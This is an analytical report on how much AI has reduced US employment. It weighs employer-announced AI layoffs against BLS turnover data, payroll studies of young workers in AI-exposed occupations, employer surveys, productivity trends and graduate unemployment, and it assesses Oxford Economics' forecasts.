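The brief's monthly range is about right. Monthly layoffs and discharges in 2025 ran from 1.60 million in March to 1.89 million in October, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (March 2026). The range now looks a little low because six months were above 1.8 million, but before the revision only October exceeded it.

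Over the whole year the BLS counted 21.2 million layoffs and discharges, 1.2 million more than in 2024. (A worker who loses two jobs in a year counts twice.) AI looks much less important beside that total than beside the announced cuts:

| Total for 2025 | Number | The 54,836 AI-attributed cuts as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| Layoffs and discharges | 21.2 million | 0.26% |
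| All separations, including quits and retirements | 62.8 million | 0.09% |

Announced cuts of every kind equal about 6% of the year's layoffs and discharges. The tally also includes workers such as the UPS drivers who took buyouts, whom the official survey would probably count as quits or retirements, so the 6% isn't the share of layoffs that employers announced.

The 0.3% figure would be AI's share of all layoffs only if AI caused none of the roughly 20 million that employers didn't announce. Nobody recorded the reasons for those layoffs. If AI had caused 4.5% of all layoffs, the share employers attributed to it in their announcements, about 960,000 people would have lost their jobs to it in 2025.

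The true figure is probably much closer to the low estimate. Restaurants, hotels, shops and construction together accounted for about 35% of all separations in January 2026, and AI can do little of that work. The information industry, which includes software publishers, accounted for less than 2%. But the high estimate is more than 17 times the low one, and the tally contains no data that would narrow the range. Both estimates also assume that employers are right about which cuts AI caused.

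AI-attributed cuts from January to November 2026 were 2.6 times as high as a year earlier, but layoffs across the economy fell. The 1 December edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) put October's layoffs and discharges at 1.6 million, down 324,000 from October 2025, while job openings had risen by 569,000. That one-month difference in layoffs is more than twice the number of cuts employers blamed on AI in 11 months, so the national figure could have fallen even if AI had displaced every worker included in those cuts.

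### Losses that nobody announces

An insurer with 200 claims clerks might lose 30 a year to other jobs and retirement. If it buys software and stops replacing those who leave, it will have 140 clerks after two years. That is 60 fewer claims jobs, without the insurer dismissing anyone or announcing any cuts.

A job that an employer never creates is even harder to detect. Suppose a software company with 50 programmers planned to hire 30 more, then decided that coding tools made the new hires unnecessary. Its headcount hasn't changed, so only a comparison with similar companies could reveal the missing jobs.

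These losses could easily outnumber the announced ones. US employers made 63.0 million hires in 2025, 1.5 million fewer than in 2024. If AI caused only 4% of that drop, it prevented more hires than the number of cuts employers blamed on it. But quits also fell by 1.3 million, leaving employers fewer vacancies to fill, so most of the drop may have nothing to do with technology. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that human resources executives find AI's effects more evident in merged roles and avoided hiring.

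Companies can also drop contractors without eliminating any positions of their own, as when a publisher stops commissioning freelance translators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online labour platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Freelancers aren't on anyone's payroll, so the official layoff figures don't include them either.

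The official data cover small firms better than the tally does. The BLS survey includes workplaces with fewer than ten employees, so it can count the job lost when a marketing agency lets its only copywriter go, but it doesn't record whether the agency now uses a chatbot.

The tally's AI count also includes only job cuts, not hires. If a bank cuts 1,000 branch jobs because of AI and hires 1,100 people to build and check its software, the AI count rises by 1,000. In the economy as a whole, employers made 63.0 million hires in 2025 and had 62.8 million separations, including 21.2 million layoffs, so they ended the year with about 200,000 more workers than they started with. Some of the new jobs exist because of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites research in which demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24% after ChatGPT came out, while demand for writing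 and translation fell sharply.

News reports use "cut" for both net job losses and announced job cuts. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes a net change, the small difference between the several million people who started jobs and the several million who left them. The 75,321 announced cuts in the same month's tally aren't part of the 6,000.

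### Young workers on company payrolls

Payroll records can show job losses that no employer announced. The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers.

They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They rank occupations by "exposure" to AI, divide them into five groups, and compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The main exposure score depends on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help someone do in half the time or less. Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that this score measures what a model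 could do in theory, not whether anyone uses it.

The results for the workforce as a whole agree with the brief. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

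The young workers' jobs disappeared mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which workers left their jobs fell after 2022 in both the most and the least AI-exposed occupations, and at least as much in the most exposed. If employers had been pushing young staff out because of AI, those rates should have risen. The difference between the occupations was in hiring, and companies that hire fewer graduates have no job cuts to announce.

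The number of missing jobs can be roughly estimated from a similar ADP sample of 4.6 million workers, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses for its monthly Canaries Dashboard. In that sample, 7.4% of workers were aged 22 to 25, and according to the payroll study, about 57% of workers that age were in the two most exposed groups. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 would then be about 40,000 jobs in the sample. The same shortfall across all 160 million or so US payroll jobs would be about 1.4 million, which is almost certainly too high because the ADP sample has a larger proportion of exposed jobs than the country does. But even if AI caused only about 15% of that 1.4 million, it would match the total number of cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023.

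### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect. They describe a pattern and then check whether other causes could explain it. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, before and after adjusting for other differences between occupations:

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points, firms observed since 2018 | Gap in percentage points, firms observed since 2021 |
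|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap or more. After all three adjustments, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero.

If something other than AI hurt the prospects of educated young people, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the education adjustment correctly removes that effect. But language models are especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. If that is why employers need fewer graduates, the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists are trying to find. The two estimates for firms observed since 2018, about 9 and 18 points, are therefore best read as a range.

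The longest argument has been about interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and SIEPR cites two papers that date the decline in hiring for exposed occupations to the months in between. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for interest rates barely changes their result and that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, their measure of interest-rate sensitivity is based on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not suit office work.

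The timing counts against an immediate effect from AI. With the broadest set of adjustments, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and it says causes other than AI probably explain the earlier decline. A delayed effect is more plausible than an immediate one because few employers could have reorganised their recruitment around a chatbot in early 2023.

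The pandemic explains only part of the decline. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when people with office jobs could work from home, and their position relative to other occupations rose by about 13 percentage points. It has since fallen by about 30 points, which erased that gain and left young workers in exposed jobs about 17 points below where they had been in 2018 and 2019.

The most direct evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from how people use it. The economists used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work alongside the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell where handing over whole tasks was more common, and the relationship weakened steadily with age. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. However, the data cover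 only one company's users, and tasks that are easy to hand to Claude may also be easy to send abroad.

There are also doubts about the sample, which has few firms with under ten employees and no new firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary published with the revision, that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, mainly because of differences in education, health care and public administration. They also say that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

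Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in public data. They measured how much employment had fallen in exposed industries relative to other industries, and compared that fall for people aged 22 to 24 and people aged 35 to 44. By the end of 2025, it was larger for the younger group, and the difference was about 16%. They repeated the calculation for the periods around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI, and got about 15% and 18%.

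The best argument against blaming AI for the whole gap is that young people in these industries have lost this much ground before. But those earlier declines came during recessions, when exposed industries also lost older workers. This time older workers' employment in those industries held up, and the relative decline was larger than in most periods without a downturn. If a weak economy were the only cause, a moderate slowdown would have hurt young workers about as much as the 2008 crisis did.

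The size of the decline also depends on the method. In a separate household survey, Meng and Chen found a gap of about 12% between young and older workers. When they gave small groups of workers the same weight as large ones, the gap shrank to about 2% and was no longer clearly different from zero.

Other researchers disagree about the cause. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, Lee Tucker found a drop in early-career hiring in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT came out, although some of the trend may have begun earlier. Meng and Chen cite a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, and one by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no such effect in Denmark. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says claims of harm to particular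 groups are premature.

That seems too cautious about whether the decline happened, since it appears in both payroll and government data, but reasonable about what caused it. AI probably explains some of the decline since 2024, though nobody has shown whether it explains most of it.

The monthly readings are inconclusive. ADP Research reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July it was 3% lower, the 34th consecutive month of year-over-year decline, according to Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*. The July decline was smaller, but one month isn't enough to show a recovery.

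### Asking employers, and counting occupations

Surveys can ask employers about AI without the publicity of a layoff announcement. SIEPR reviews two large ones:

- The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers a representative sample of US businesses. About 20% of firms use AI, but only 5% report any effect on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses.
- The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys executives. Eighty per cent said that their investments in AI hadn't yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

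These answers support the brief's main claim. Most executives see no effect, and a confidential survey gives them little reason to distort their answers.

The Census result also suggests that the tally misses many small cases. If 5% of firms report an effect and half of those report losses, AI has reduced employment at one firm in 40. The United States has several million employers, so that would be more than 100,000 firms. Even if the 5% referred only to firms that use AI, it would be tens of thousands. The tally records a few hundred job-cut plans a month for all reasons combined.

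But a survey of firms counts each firm once, whatever its size. Even if as many firms add jobs as cut them, there could be a large net loss if a few of the firms cutting jobs are huge. Executives may also answer that headcount hasn't changed when it would have grown without AI.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board studied job advertisements instead and found no sign that adopting AI had reduced them. SIEPR also cites a study by the payments company Ramp, in which firms that bought AI for business use increased their employment by 10% over the next two years. This shows that firms can buy AI without cutting staff, but it doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because growing companies are more likely to buy new software.

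The brief's point that AI adoption at large firms had stalled is now out of date, since by mid-2026 every survey SIEPR reviewed showed rapid growth. Part of the rise in the Census Bureau's figures is artificial, because in November 2025 the bureau began asking about any use of AI rather than only its use "to produce goods and services."

The Yale Budget Lab tracks which occupations Americans work in. If AI were wiping out some occupations, workers would move into others and the mix would change unusually fast. Rogelberg reported that, as of early February 2026, the mix had changed since ChatGPT's release, but not fast enough to suggest a major disruption. The lab also found no increase in how long people from occupations exposed to AI stay unemployed.

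These measures would detect the collapse of an occupation but could easily miss what the payroll study found. If software companies hire fewer 23-year-olds and keep more 45-year-olds, the number of programmers may not change. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer also doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. The lab's Martha Gimbel expects the next big test to come in a recession, when employers have to cut costs and may adopt AI much more quickly.

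SIEPR's own comparison has a similar result and a similar weakness. Between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI had been putting large numbers of experienced office workers out of work, unemployment should have risen clearly more in the most exposed fifth.

### Whether productivity should have risen

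The brief's first supporting argument is about productivity, the amount an economy produces per worker or per hour of work. "If AI were already replacing labour at scale, productivity growth should be accelerating," Oxford Economics wrote. "Generally, it isn't." If software takes over someone's job and the company produces as much as before, its output per worker rises.

The argument is sound, but it works only for very large changes. The 54,694 AI-attributed cuts in the brief equal about 0.03% of US payroll jobs. If software had fully replaced all of those workers, output per worker would have risen by about 0.03%, too little to detect in data the brief described as "weak and volatile". To raise productivity by 1%, employers would have to replace about 1.6 million workers without losing any output. The lack of faster productivity growth is therefore good evidence that AI hadn't replaced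 millions of people by 2025, but it can't show whether the tally's figure is too high.

The argument also doesn't apply when employers cut jobs to pay for AI or because they hope to automate the work later. These companies may even produce less for a while.

SIEPR gives further reasons why productivity gains from AI might not yet appear. Measured productivity can fall at first, because companies have to spend time and money reorganising. In one call centre, an AI assistant raised overall productivity by 15%, and novice and less skilled workers resolved about 30% more issues per hour, but gains like that affect only some of the tasks in an economy. These delays make the productivity figures a poor guide to how useful AI is. They weaken the brief's argument less, because a company that hasn't yet managed to get more done with AI probably hasn't replaced many people with it.

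Faster productivity growth wouldn't prove that AI is replacing workers either. US productivity grew quickly for a time after the pandemic, and Oxford Economics attributed this to companies making better use of workers they had kept through the slump, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. AI can also make workers more productive without replacing them, and Oxford Economics said in its March 2026 briefing that there was "plenty of evidence" that it was doing so.

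Spending on AI complicates the test further. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026), published on 23 February, estimated that this spending added 0.4 percentage points to US GDP in 2025 and would add about as much in 2026. If the spending raises output more than it raises employment, output per worker rises even if no company has replaced anyone with AI.

By February 2026 Oxford Economics expected the economy to need few new workers, and it forecast that US employers would add fewer than 40,000 jobs a month during the year (Fortune, 2026). It expected earlier investment in research and development to start to raise productivity, with AI playing a bigger role later in the decade. So if productivity growth speeds up in the next year or two, the firm could attribute this to that investment rather than to AI replacing workers. That explanation may be right, but it would mean that the test in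 the January brief could only provide evidence against replacement.

### Graduate unemployment

The second argument concerns recent graduates, whose unemployment rate in the United States rose from about 3.9% in November 2022 to 5.5% in March 2025. Many commentators blamed AI for taking over the work of junior staff. Oxford Economics thought the rise was "cyclical rather than structural", as Lichtenberg quotes it, meaning that a weaker economy had caused it and it would pass.

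The brief gave several reasons, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The rate had fallen back to about 4.9% by August 2025, which would be odd if AI's effect were steadily growing. It had also moved roughly in line with unemployment among other graduates, and any change in that relationship seemed to have begun before generative AI was widely used. In past downturns, too, graduate unemployment had risen more sharply than overall unemployment.

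The first of these reasons no longer holds. SIEPR, using figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. That is at least as high as the 5.5% peak that the brief described as past. The 0.1-point difference means little, especially if one figure covers a month and the other a quarter, but the improvement in 2025 didn't last.

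Oxford Economics also found that between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, graduate unemployment rose most in countries where overall unemployment rose most, such as Canada and the United States. It changed much less in Japan and South Korea. This pattern fits a general slowdown, but because overall unemployment includes graduates, it would also fit an AI effect that was stronger in some countries than in others. A better test would compare graduate unemployment in countries with similar economies but different levels of AI use.

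The supply of graduates is a more convincing part of the explanation. The share of Americans aged 22 to 27 with a university education rose from 32% in 2019 to 35%, and in the Eurozone the share of 25- to 29-year-olds rose from 39% to 45% by 2024. More graduates were competing for jobs just as employers advertised fewer. But this gradual increase can't by itself explain a sudden change in 2022, and it doesn't explain why young workers in the payroll study did worse in exposed occupations than in others.

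The unemployment rate isn't a good measure of that difference, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but takes a job as a home health aide isn't unemployed. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment of home health aides has recently grown faster among 22- to 25-year-olds than among older workers, while employment of young software developers has fallen sharply. Graduate unemployment could return to normal even if the entry-level jobs that graduates trained for never came back.

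The economy in late 2026 should help distinguish between the explanations. Layoffs are down from a year earlier and job openings are up. If graduates' troubles were mainly cyclical, their unemployment rate should fall and young workers should begin to regain jobs exposed to AI. If that doesn't happen, the brief's explanation will be hard to defend.

### What Oxford Economics has forecast since

Oxford Economics predicted that AI wouldn't push up unemployment much, and so far that looks right. Scripps News reported that US unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, even though payrolls shrank by 6,000. Forecasters had expected payrolls to grow by 90,000.

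Low unemployment is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because AI can reduce hiring considerably without raising unemployment if fewer people are looking for work. According to Fortune, the firm assumed in its February forecast that the supply of workers would stay so weak that employers would need to add almost no jobs to keep the unemployment rate steady. The firm also expected AI adoption to start weighing on payrolls, alongside policy uncertainty and overhiring in earlier years.

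Oxford Economics argued in its March briefing that mass job destruction, which it called improbable, would require both huge gains in productivity and AI that mostly replaces workers instead of helping them. It added that if AI lowered inflation and left many people without work, central banks and governments would probably respond with lower interest rates, tax cuts or more spending.

Such policies would support overall employment, which is what matters for a forecast of the unemployment rate. They would do less for the young workers in the payroll study. Cheaper borrowing might persuade a software company to expand, but not to hire junior programmers if it no longer had work for them.
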